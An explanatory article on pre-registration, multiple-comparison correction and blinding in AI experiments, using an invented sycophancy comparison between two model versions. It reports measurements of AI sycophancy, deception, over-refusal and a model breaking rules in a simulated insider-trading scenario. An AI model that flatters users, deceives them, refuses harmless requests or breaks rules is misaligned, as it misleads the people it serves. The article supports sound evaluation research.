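# Pre-registration, Multiple-Comparison Correction, Blinding and Inter-Rater Reliability in AI Experiments

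## How AI experiments produce false findings

Pre-registration, multiple-comparison correction, blinding and inter-rater reliability are safeguards that researchers use to limit false findings. A false finding is a reported effect or difference that does not exist in the systems under study. For example, researchers might report that a new chatbot flatters its users less than the old one when it flatters them just as much. Researchers in medicine and psychology developed these safeguards for experiments on patients and volunteers, and AI evaluators, who measure how AI systems behave, have begun to use them. Some of their experiments test a model directly, and others study people who work or learn with AI. In many of these experiments, an AI judge, which is a language model that grades the outputs of other models or of people, scores the results.

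According to Chandrahas in *evalci* (2026), researchers usually compare language models by reporting one accuracy figure per model and calling the higher one better, without checking whether chance could explain the gap. Chandrahas reanalysed a public comparison of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were too small to rule out chance after correction for the 36 possible pairs of models.

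### The basic statistics, on one example

The example used throughout is invented. An institute wants to know whether an old and a new version of the same language model differ on five behaviours: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, over-refusal (turning down harmless requests), unsafe compliance (helping with harmful ones) and unsupported claims. It collects 1,000 responses from each version. An AI judge marks whether each response shows each behaviour, and people score a subset of the responses to check the judge.

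Suppose the judge marks 200 of the old version's 1,000 responses (20%) as sycophantic and 160 of the new version's 1,000 (16%). The institute would like to report an improvement, but two batches of 1,000 responses from the same version would also seldom give the same count, because a model's output varies from prompt to prompt and from run to run.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no effect, which here means that both versions are sycophantic at the same underlying rate. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions were true. For rates of 20% and 16%, the usual test for two independent proportions gives a p-value of about 0.02. Researchers call an effect statistically significant when the p-value is at or below a *significance threshold* that they fix in advance, by convention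 0.05. The institute declares a difference because 0.02 is below that threshold.

A p-value of 0.02 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 2% chance of being true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) puts this first in a list of 25 common misreadings. It explains that the calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot give the probability of that hypothesis. The paper also stresses the other assumptions behind a p-value, including that nobody selected the result for presentation because its p-value was small. If the institute had tried six wordings of the judge's instructions and kept the one that gave 0.02, the figure would no longer have its stated meaning.

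A *false positive*, or Type I error, is a test result that indicates an effect where none exists. For example, the institute might report that the new version is less sycophantic when the two versions are equally sycophantic. A *false negative*, or Type II error, is a test result that misses an effect that exists. If the new version deceives users more often but the difference does not reach the threshold, the institute may release it believing that nothing has changed.

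*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. With 1,000 responses per version and a starting rate of 20%, the institute's test has a power of about 0.8 to detect a fall of 4.8 percentage points, but only about 0.2 to detect a fall of two points. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) advises evaluators to calculate beforehand how many cases they need, based on the smallest difference that would matter, but notes that the field has not yet agreed on acceptable thresholds for many measures.

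A 95% *confidence interval* is a range produced by a method that, over many repetitions under valid assumptions, captures the true value 95% of the time. The interval for the fall in sycophancy is 0.6 to 7.4 percentage points. This is more useful than "significant" because it shows that the improvement might be trivial or might remove more than a third of the problem. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of how people read such results, reports that intervals lead to fewer mistakes than significance tests, although many readers still overstate the certainty that a given interval contains the true value.

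### What share of findings is false

With a threshold of 0.05, a test of an effect that doesn't exist will still declare one about 5% of the time. Readers often take this to mean that one finding in twenty is false, but the share of declared effects that are false also depends on power and on how many of the tested hypotheses were true. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) works through the arithmetic for candidate drugs, and the same proportions can apply to the institute.

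Say the institute tests 100 hypotheses about its models over some years, and 10 of them are true. With a power of 0.8 it detects 8 of the 10. The remaining 90 are false, and at a threshold of 0.05 an average of 4.5 of them come out significant anyway. The institute declares 12.5 effects, of which 4.5 do not exist, and 4.5 / 12.5 is 36%. In general, where π is the proportion of hypotheses that are true and α the real false-positive rate:

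share of false findings = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + power × π]

Colquhoun called this share the "false discovery rate". A year later, in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra* (2015), he conceded that the name may have been a mistake, because statisticians already used it in work on multiple comparisons.

The 36% figure applies when the institute runs one properly planned test per hypothesis and reports it honestly. If hidden flexibility in its methods raises the real false-positive rate to 0.30 while its reports still cite 0.05, 27 of the 90 false hypotheses come out significant, along with 8 true ones. The false share of significant findings is then 27 / 35, or 77%. Flexibility would also make some more true effects significant, but even if the institute detected all ten, the false share would be 73%.

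A false-positive rate of 0.30 is easy to reach. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated 15,000 data sets with no real effect and tested how common analysis choices changed the false-positive rate. Choosing between two outcome measures or their average raised it from 5% to 9.5%. The further option of adding ten participants per group if the first result was not significant raised it to 14.4%, and the option of accounting for gender raised it to 30.9%. With the option of dropping one of three experimental conditions as well, it reached 60.7%. These rates assume a researcher who uses every available option and counts any significant result as a success, so they show how high flexibility can push the rate. The average study's rate may be lower.

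*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) had already modeled such bias with a term u, the proportion of otherwise negative analyses that researchers report as findings. The false-positive rate then becomes 0.05 + 0.95u, so a u of about 0.26 produces the 0.30 above. In the formula, bias also makes true effects more likely to be reported, and with this u, 76% of reported findings are false.

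| True hypotheses per 100 | Power | Real false-positive rate | True effects declared | False effects declared | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 2 | 4.5 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 8 | 27 | 77% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 40 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 40 | 15 | 27% |

The results depend heavily on the first column, which is a guess. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, call Colquhoun's 10% "wholly unrealistic", though they admit they don't know the true figure either. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree with Ioannidis that false claims are more common than many suspect, but find his proof partly circular because his model allows even good studies to supply only modest evidence. The calculation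 also sorts hypotheses into true and false, a scheme that *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* traces to the reading of medical diagnostic tests. This scheme fits AI comparisons only loosely, because two versions of a model probably differ at least slightly on almost any behaviour, so "true" has to mean roughly "large enough to matter". The 36% and 77% illustrate how the quantities move together and are not estimates of how much AI research is wrong. Changing the guess does not remove the effect of flexibility, which in the table more than doubles the false share at 10 true hypotheses and more than quadruples it at 50.

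### Four routes to a false finding

Flexibility of this kind comes from *researcher degrees of freedom*, the defensible choices of model, prompt, settings, exclusions and analysis that can change a result. *P-hacking* is trying several of these choices and reporting the one that gives the wanted answer, knowingly or not. AI experiments are unusually open to it because another run takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas recruiting more human participants takes time and money (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an estimate drift towards a number seen just before, using 2,430 set-ups of one experiment. Some set-ups produced strong anchoring, some none and some the reverse. A researcher could have published any of these results with a truthful description of the method. Pre-registration guards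 against this by having researchers deposit a time-stamped plan of their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data.

Testing several behaviours can also produce a false finding, even without any choices by the researchers. The institute tests five behaviours. If the versions were identical on all five and the tests were independent, it would still have a 23% chance of finding at least one significant difference. Multiple-comparison corrections address this by requiring stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows.

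Scorers can also bias the results. Someone who worked on the new version and can see which responses came from it may score its borderline answers too generously. Simmons and colleagues cite a large literature showing that people readily interpret ambiguous information in their own favour, and whether a polite answer counts as sycophantic is often ambiguous. An AI judge that sees version labels could show the same bias. Blinding means keeping participants, raters or analysts from knowing which condition an item belongs to.

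Scoring can also be unreliable without any bias towards a hoped-for result. If two careful raters disagree on half of the responses, at least one of them is measuring something other than the behaviour in question. Random errors mostly hide real differences, but systematic errors can create false ones. For example, a judge that tends to mark long answers as less sycophantic will favour whichever version writes longer answers. Researchers usually guard against unreliable scoring by checking inter-rater reliability, the extent to which independent raters give the same item the same score, using statistics such as Cohen's kappa that discount agreement by chance.

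In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models redo 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies. They tested 2,361 hypotheses on the new labels, treating the conclusions from human labels as the truth. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for half. Missed effects were more common than false positives, and the error rate approached 70% where p-values lay near 0.05. These errors occur even when a researcher picks a reasonable model and prompt without trying to get a particular result. A researcher free to choose among the models and a handful of reworded prompts could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses that had no effect behind them. The human labels surely contain mistakes too, so the exact percentages are less firm than they look, but the gap between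 31% and 94.4% is large enough to show that free choice makes the problem of unreliable scoring much worse.

### Confirmatory and exploratory work

*Confirmatory* analysis tests a hypothesis that the researchers fixed in advance, while *exploratory* analysis looks for hypotheses in the data. If the institute plans to test whether the new version is less sycophantic and follows that plan, the result is confirmatory. If someone then notices that deception seems to have risen in long conversations, that finding is exploratory, however small the p-value.

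*An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research* argues that only analyses researchers committed to beforehand should be called "confirmatory", and that the common statistical tests are valid only for these. The tests assume, as Greenland and colleagues emphasise, that nobody chose the analysis for its result. A reader of the deception finding cannot tell whether the institute looked at one subgroup or sixty. Most hypotheses still come from exploration, so the institute should follow up the rise in deception even though it was not in the plan, by testing the idea on new responses.

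Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, argue that a confirmatory comparison of computational methods, including machine learning methods, requires more than fresh data. It needs a precise hypothesis about existing methods and a study designed to test it, so repeating an exploratory comparison with a new random seed or on a slightly different collection of datasets is not enough. They surveyed 115 biostatistics articles and argue that most published work of this type is exploratory, including some presented as confirmatory. They also treat exploratory and confirmatory research as ends of a continuum, which seems right for AI evaluation, where a team may fix the five behaviours in advance and still be adjusting the judge's instructions a week later.

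### The replication crisis

The safeguards have their present standing largely because psychologists found that they could not repeat many of their field's results. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from three journals for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), using the original materials where available and samples large enough to give high power. Results were significant in 97% of the original studies but in only 36% of the replications. If the original effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the 97 positive results should have been significant again, but only 35 were. The effects in the replications were on average half the size. Studies with stronger original evidence replicated more often. Of the 32 with an original p-value below 0.001, 20 were significant again, compared with 2 of the 11 with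 a p-value above 0.04.

A failed replication does not prove that the original was a false positive, as the Open Science Collaboration warned. The second study may have missed a real effect or differed from the first in some way that mattered. Still, later work points in the same direction. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, of which 49% replicated, with a median effect less than half the original size. In a companion project, summarised in the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers in whatever way they thought best. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within a narrow margin of the published result, though 74% reached the same conclusion. Because the analysts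 used the original data, the spread came entirely from defensible choices of analysis.

Pre-registration became one of the most widely endorsed reforms in psychology, though clinical trials had long required registration, and the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov dates from 2000. In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) urged machine learning researchers to adopt it too. They saw the same habits in machine learning as in psychology, such as trying various ideas against a benchmark and publishing only the most promising, but cautioned that the analogy has limits because machine learning is fundamentally an applied field. They also cited a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting, and suggested asking machine learning researchers the same questions.

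## What pre-registration is and what an AI evaluation plan must fix

A pre-registration is a time-stamped plan that researchers write before they collect data and usually deposit in an online registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted. The AsPredicted form, reprinted in *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021), has eight questions. Researchers state whether they already have data, what hypothesis they are testing, how they will measure the main outcome, which conditions they will compare, which analyses they will run, which observations they will exclude, how many they will collect, and anything else they want to fix.

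Researchers may still depart from the plan or explore the data freely, as long as they report that they did so. Readers can compare the plan with the finished paper. If the institute registers sycophancy as its main outcome and then announces a fall in deception, readers can see that deception was not the main outcome it set out to test.

Registering a plan before collecting data is harder in AI research than in medicine. A patient's outcome doesn't exist until the trial has run, whereas a released model is always available, as Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, so a researcher can run the experiment first and write the supposed plan afterwards. Much of the recent work on pre-registration for AI tries to prevent this.

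### Neighbouring practices

In a *registered report*, a journal's reviewers assess the plan before the study begins. If they accept it, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. With an ordinary pre-registration, a journal can still reject a well-run study because it found no effect. Reviewers of a registered report can also correct a flawed design before any data are collected, whereas a registry accepts plans without judging their quality.

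Clinical trial registration differs from AI pre-registration mainly in being compulsory. Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) write in *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for AI evaluations, that in most jurisdictions researchers must register their methods and analysis plans and get regulators' approval beforehand. Compulsory registration makes it harder for a drug company to hide a trial that went badly. An AI developer that registers voluntarily can choose which evaluations to register and not disclose the rest.

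Machine learning researchers have their own safeguard, the *held-out test set*, which is a set of examples they keep apart while building a model and use once at the end. It prevents them from fitting the model to the test examples, but they can still choose the question that makes the model look best. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) show this in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* with the task of predicting how far social media posts spread. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was right almost 100% of the time, largely because few posts do. When the task was to predict the number of re-posts, the same kind of model on the same data explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher could use the test set correctly and publish either result. Many experiments on the behaviour of language models have no test set to hold out, as Vaccaro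 notes, because the researchers write the prompts for each experiment.

Shared code lets other people rerun an experiment and check that they get the same numbers. Vaccaro argues that this shows only that the chosen setup is reproducible, and does not reveal the other prompts, models and settings the researchers tried first.

AI developers also set their own risk thresholds in advance. A company might promise to withhold a model that could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The promise constrains what the company does after a result, but usually leaves much of the test procedure unspecified. If the company can choose the prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring after seeing some results, it can keep a model below the threshold without changing the threshold. A pre-registered evaluation can fix every detail of the measurement, but it need not commit the company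 to any action.

### The choices open in an AI experiment

Vaccaro sorts 31 researcher degrees of freedom in experiments with AI agents into seven groups, from the choice of model to the choice of what to report. Several of them can reverse a conclusion on their own.

A product name may not identify a model precisely, because it can cover several versions and developers update proprietary models without notice. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) raises this problem in its guide to language-model ratings. If the institute collects the old version's responses in March and the new version's in June, an unannounced change to either version could explain the difference in their responses.

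*Temperature* is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) ran a simulated insider-trading scenario 300 times at each of several temperatures. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6, while a Mistral model broke them consistently at every temperature. Repeating the 300 runs at one fixed temperature shifted the rates by 3 to 10 percentage points, far less than the 48-point difference between DeepSeek V3.1's two rates. Depending on the temperature chosen, a researcher could truthfully report that DeepSeek V3.1 seldom breaks the rules or that it breaks them in more than half of runs.

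The evidence on how much prompt wording affects AI judges is mixed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), researchers gave two AI judges the same ten questions under two sets of instructions that differed in style but not in meaning. The majority verdict flipped in 5 of the 20 cases. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that wording overall accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the estimated safety score on a safety benchmark, while the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8%. A further 12.4% came from wordings that affected some judges differently from others. The two results are compatible because most of Messing's items were plainly safe, so rewording could flip few verdicts, and the first experiment was very small. An evaluator can't know beforehand how much wording will matter, so the plan should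 fix both the judge and its instructions.

Refusals are easy to overlook. Suppose the old version refuses 20 of its 1,000 prompts and the new version refuses 100. If the institute counts refusals as responses that aren't sycophantic, the rates remain 20% and 16%, with a p-value of about 0.02. If it drops refusals, the rates become 200 out of 980 (20.4%) and 160 out of 900 (17.8%), and the p-value rises to about 0.15. Both rules are defensible, but the institute could announce an improvement only under the first.

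Retries can distort a result even more. If a model refuses a harmless request one time in five, and the institute's software resends each refused request up to twice, the recorded refusal rate drops from 20% to 0.8%. *Parsing*, the step in which software turns a written answer into a score, can also go wrong without anyone noticing. If a judge writes "not sycophantic", a program that only searches for the word "sycophantic" will record a yes.

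The remaining choices are familiar from psychology. The institute could measure the share of sycophantic responses or an average score out of ten, and it could keep or exclude very short answers. It could also decide when to stop collecting responses as the results came in. If it tested for a difference after every 200 responses per version and stopped at the first significant result, its false-positive rate over five tests would be about 14% rather than 5%.

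These choices multiply, as Vaccaro's simulation of anchoring shows. Vaccaro combined nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families with three system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message). One told the model to answer as a human would, one offered an incentive, and one did neither. Vaccaro also varied the anchor's distance from a plausible answer (three levels), the way the prompt introduced it (three versions), the quantity to estimate (five questions) and whether the analysis dropped outliers. That makes 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications.

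Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index for each model, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if it pulls estimates towards itself. Human studies typically give values between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' values ran from clearly negative to above 1.0. A researcher could pick three models that happened to show anchoring, each from a different family, and present them as a robustness check.

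Arbitrary choices explain only part of that spread. Nine models may really differ in how strongly they anchor, and five questions may differ in how much anchoring they produce, so even an honest researcher would find that variation. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor. But it does establish that "language models show anchoring" is too loose a hypothesis to test until someone specifies the models, questions and prompts.

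### Templates for AI research

In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the main archive of papers on language technology and found only four that mentioned pre-registration. They drafted pre-registration questions for different kinds of study, including error analysis, where researchers read through a system's mistakes. The error analysis questions covered what errors the researchers expected, how they would sample the outputs and how many judges would assess them.

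In 2023, Hofman and colleagues proposed a two-phase form for pre-registering predictive models. Before any training, researchers state the question, the data, the metrics and the simpler methods they will compare against. After choosing a final model but before opening the test set, they describe the model, declare whether they have already seen the test data and list any changes to their earlier answers. The split suits predictive modeling because researchers can't describe the final model at the outset.

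Vaccaro's 2026 template is for experiments in which the model is the subject. Researchers first record the exact version of each model (for example, "gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than "GPT-4"), the settings, the limits on length and retries, and the date of access. They also copy every prompt word for word, because a summary would leave room for changes.

Researchers also disclose their pilot history, including how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. If someone tried fifteen prompts before registering one, the registered prompt may have been chosen because it gave the expected pattern. Trying many prompts is not necessarily wrong, but readers should be able to take that possibility into account.

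Researchers separate confirmatory analyses from exploratory ones. For each confirmatory analysis, they name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result. If an AI judge does the scoring, researchers give its version and instructions and explain what they will do when judges disagree or refuse to answer. They also decide in advance how to treat refusals and malformed responses from the models being tested.

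A plan to check a result across several models or prompts must list all of them beforehand, and all of them must be reported afterwards. Three successes out of three are much stronger evidence than three out of six with the failures left out. A plan can also help address the objection that any single wording is arbitrary by specifying a set of wordings and a rule for combining their results. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* recommends six to ten checked paraphrases, which are easy to add.

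The template also allows staged studies, provided the researchers write the decision rules first. In Vaccaro's example, if pilot accuracy is below 20%, the researchers will lengthen the context by 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and if it is above 90%, they will switch to harder items from a reserve set. Finally, researchers state what data and code they will share and attest that they have not begun to collect data. Vaccaro concedes that the attestation can't guarantee honesty, but researchers who had already begun would have to lie about it rather than simply not mention it.

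PREP-Eval divides an evaluation project into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Registration is step 3.2, the last step before data collection. The evaluators deposit their goals, methods, planned analysis and project plan, leaving out sensitive details such as team members' names. In step 6.4, the last step of the project, they write the final report, attach the prompts and scoring rubrics, explain every departure from the registered plan and upload the report to the registry.

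The protocol is looser than Vaccaro's template between those two steps. Pilot tests come at step 4.1, after registration, and evaluators may adjust the procedure in response. At step 5.1 they first look at the data and may then revise the analysis or set new exclusion rules if they document the reasons. A result that depends on such a revision is exploratory, even if the evaluators explain the revision carefully at step 6.4. Carro and colleagues intend the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams and advise against it for purely exploratory work, routine tests and very short deadlines. It also applies less directly to studies of how AI affects its users, for which they suggest drawing on practices from psychology.

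Thomas and colleagues propose a more drastic solution to the problem that the model already exists. Researchers develop their method on current models, register it, and then run the confirmatory test on the first suitable model to come out afterwards, so nobody can tune a prompt to that model before registering. The plan must define "suitable" precisely enough for an outsider to apply the definition to any new release, for example by developer, price and a minimum benchmark score. Thomas and colleagues registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. The institute wants to compare two particular versions, so it can't just test the next model released, but it could register its plan before the developer gives it access to the new version.

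### Proving that a secret plan existed

A time-stamped plan need not be public. Researchers can keep a registration private until they finish the study, so they needn't worry that a rival will take the idea. AI evaluators may also want to keep their plans private because the plans may contain test prompts, and a developer who saw them could train a model to do well on them. Under PREP-Eval, evaluators can register privately and show the plan only to a review board or another trusted party.

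They can also prove that a plan existed without showing it to anyone, by publishing its *cryptographic hash*. A hash function converts a file of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and the slightest change gives an unrelated one: the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to construct two different files with the same hash. The institute would proceed as follows:

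1. It finishes the plan and adds a long random string to the file. Without this string, someone who could guess the plan's likely wording could hash each guess and look for a match.
2. It computes the hash and publishes it somewhere that an outside party dates, such as a registry.
3. It runs the evaluation.
4. It releases the file. Anyone can now compute the hash again and compare it with the published one.

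If the two hashes match, the institute had exactly this file when it published the hash. Changing even one character makes the check fail. *ContextEcho* (2026), a test of how models' personas drift in long coding sessions, published hashes for 15 planning documents. Six of the copies sent to reviewers fail the check, only because the researchers had replaced the line that listed the authors' names.

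The hash itself contains no date. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the researchers saved one of their criteria at 17:40 on 12 August 2026, after three early runs had suggested it, and recorded its formal hash at 21:47, after reading the results. They therefore don't call that test pre-registered, although a reader who saw only a valid hash might have assumed it was. A hash also doesn't show that there was only one plan. The institute could publish ten hashes, each for a different hypothesis, and later reveal only the plan that worked. Van Miltenburg and colleagues note that ordinary registries have the same weakness. Readers should therefore expect an evaluator to account for every hash it has published.

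Some researchers go further and tie the plan to the run. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) registered a plan on OSF, then derived the experiment's random seeds (the numbers that determine its random choices) from the plan's hash and a random value generated later. The seeds, and therefore that run, couldn't have existed before the plan. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the log of one run records which saved version of the rules the run used, and the run began 18 seconds after the researchers saved that version. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) locked some of its test data in software that released the data only after the plan was filed.

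The first two methods prove that the reported run came after the plan, but they can't rule out an earlier, unreported run with other seeds. Locking the test data gives better protection, although the person who set the lock can usually remove it. For a model that anyone can now query, the strongest evidence is still that the researchers registered their plan before they had access to the model.

### A plan for the sycophancy comparison

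The plan below is for the institute's comparison of the two versions. The model names are invented.

| Item | What the institute registers |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The new version gives sycophantic responses at a lower rate than the old one. |
| Models | helper-4.1 (build of 3 February 2026) and helper-4.2 (build of 14 September 2026), through the developer's programming interface, from 5 to 9 October 2026. Requests alternate between the versions. |
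| Settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 800 tokens per response, no system prompt. |
| Prompts | The 2,000 user messages in the attached file, word for word. A random draw assigns 1,000 to each version. |
| Judge | judge-2 (build of 1 June 2026) at temperature 0, with the attached instructions. It answers Y or N for each behaviour. |
| Primary outcome | The share of each version's valid responses that the judge marks Y for sycophancy. |
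| Refusals | A refusal is a valid response and counts as not sycophantic. The institute also reports the number of refusals for each version. |
| Retries and exclusions | If a technical fault leaves a response empty or incomplete, the software resends the request once with the same settings. After a second fault the institute excludes the response. The same rule applies if the judge answers anything but Y or N. |
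| Sample size and stopping | 1,000 responses per version, for a power of about 0.8 to detect a fall from 20% to 15.2%. Nobody calculates a rate until all the responses are in. |
| Test | A two-sided test for two independent proportions, with a threshold of 0.05 and a 95% confidence interval. |
| Other behaviours | Deception, over-refusal, unsafe compliance and unsupported claims are secondary outcomes. The attached analysis script contains the correction for multiple comparisons. |
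| What counts as failure | If the p-value is above 0.05, or the new version's rate is higher, the institute reports that it did not find an improvement. If it has to exclude more than 2% of either version's responses, it reports a failed run and draws no conclusion. |
| Pilot history | The institute tried six wordings of the judge's instructions on 200 responses from the old version and kept the one that best matched human scores. It has not yet had access to the new version. |

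The random draw gives each version its own set of prompts, as a test for two independent proportions requires. If both versions answered the same 1,000 prompts, the institute would need a test for paired data. The pilot is harmless because the institute used only one version and chose the judge's wording by how well the judge's scores matched human scores. It had no difference between versions to look at, so it couldn't have chosen the wording that gave the largest one.

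A first draft of a plan is rarely this exact. The institute might have begun with a line such as:

> We will compare the sycophancy of the two versions after removing unusable responses.

This looks like a commitment, but "unusable" may or may not include refusals, so the institute could obtain a p-value of 0.02 or of 0.15 from the same responses and claim to have followed its plan both times. A repaired version leaves one reading:

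> We will compare the share of valid responses that the judge marks as sycophantic. A refusal is valid and counts as not sycophantic. We will exclude a response only if a technical fault leaves it empty or incomplete twice.

Hofman and colleagues saw this kind of vagueness when they watched six doctoral students use their form to plan a model that would predict depression in teenagers. Several students listed options instead of committing to one. One considered registering two different ways of filling in missing answers. Another planned to reduce a rating scale to two categories but did not specify how until reminded. All six had experience of predictive modelling, so the vagueness probably came less from a lack of knowledge than from how easy it is to overlook a decision that still has to be made. One way to test a plan is to give it to a colleague outside the project, along with some made-up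 data, and see whether they can produce a single answer without asking a question.

Even with an exact plan, researchers may need to fix a fault that nobody foresaw, such as software that cuts off the last line of every prompt. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) set a rule for such repairs in advance. If a repair changed the text sent to the model, the order of requests, the parsing or the scoring, the new results had to go under a new label, separate from the earlier results. This let the researchers fix errors midway without mixing responses from two different experiments.

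## Whether pre-registration prevents false findings

The case for pre-registration rests on three premises: hidden flexibility raises the rate of false positives, a registered plan removes or exposes that flexibility, and somebody compares the finished paper with the plan. A vague plan leaves the flexibility in place, and researchers can depart from even an exact plan without consequences if nobody reads it.

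The simulations by Simmons and colleagues showed how much flexibility in data collection and analysis can raise the false-positive rate. They did not measure how often researchers exploit that flexibility or how much pre-registration restrains them. The best evidence on those questions comes from sciences that adopted pre-registration before AI research did.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

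*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

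A before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of registration, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that theirs does. Tougher comparisons don't seem to explain the drop, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo control. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to improve outcomes, and the funder had become more closely involved in running the trials. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials had received funding before the registry opened in 2000, so their investigators can only have registered them after the projects had begun.

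Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of these trials could have reported a success.

In psychology, the results depend on the kind of registration. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 standard papers. The data supported each paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

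*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) found no such difference for ordinary pre-registration. It compared 193 registered studies, excluding registered reports, with unregistered studies on similar topics from the same year. In the registered studies, 69% of results were positive, against 68% in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the registered studies, but chance could explain the gap. The clear differences were in planning. Registered studies more often calculated their statistical power (55% against 23%) and had larger samples (a median of 216 people against 116).

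The near-equal percentages may hide a real difference, because van den Akker and colleagues counted results differently in the two groups. They looked up the result for each hypothesis in the registered papers, but counted almost every result in the unregistered ones, including minor results that the authors may never have predicted. They acknowledge that this probably lowered the 68% for unregistered papers. They also summarise two earlier comparisons that found a lower share of positive results with registration (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both mixed registered reports with ordinary registrations.

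Because journals accept registered reports before the results exist, studies that find nothing still get published, and some of the 44% probably reflects this rather than fewer false positives in each study. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, authors may also make only minor changes to the accepted plan, and only with the editor's approval, so the editor has the plan and can enforce it.

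None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to register or not. Those who register may already be more careful, or may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt. The share of positive results is also only an indirect measure of false findings, because a field that tested mostly true hypotheses with high power would report many correct positive results.

### Vague plans and unread plans

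Ordinary registration may achieve little, partly because many plans are too loose to constrain researchers. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Registered and unregistered studies had similar distributions of results, but registered studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. The published version (2024) adds that registrations often lack such a plan, or enough detail to restrain researchers once they have the data.

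In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked the papers that *Psychological Science* published with a pre-registration badge between February 2015 and November 2017 against their plans. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans. For four of these they couldn't establish which document was the final plan, and the other seven lacked something basic, such as the statistical analysis or the sample size. In 24 of the remaining 27 studies, the paper departed from the plan in at least one respect without fully disclosing it. Thirteen studies had undisclosed changes to the analysis, and 12 had undisclosed changes to the exclusion rules.

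The figure of 24 in 27 overstates the problem, because even an extra analysis or a copying error counted as a departure. Undisclosed exclusions are more serious because they can reverse a conclusion, as dropping refusals did in the institute's comparison. Later papers may not be much better. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, 28% of its sample, followed their plans or disclosed every departure.

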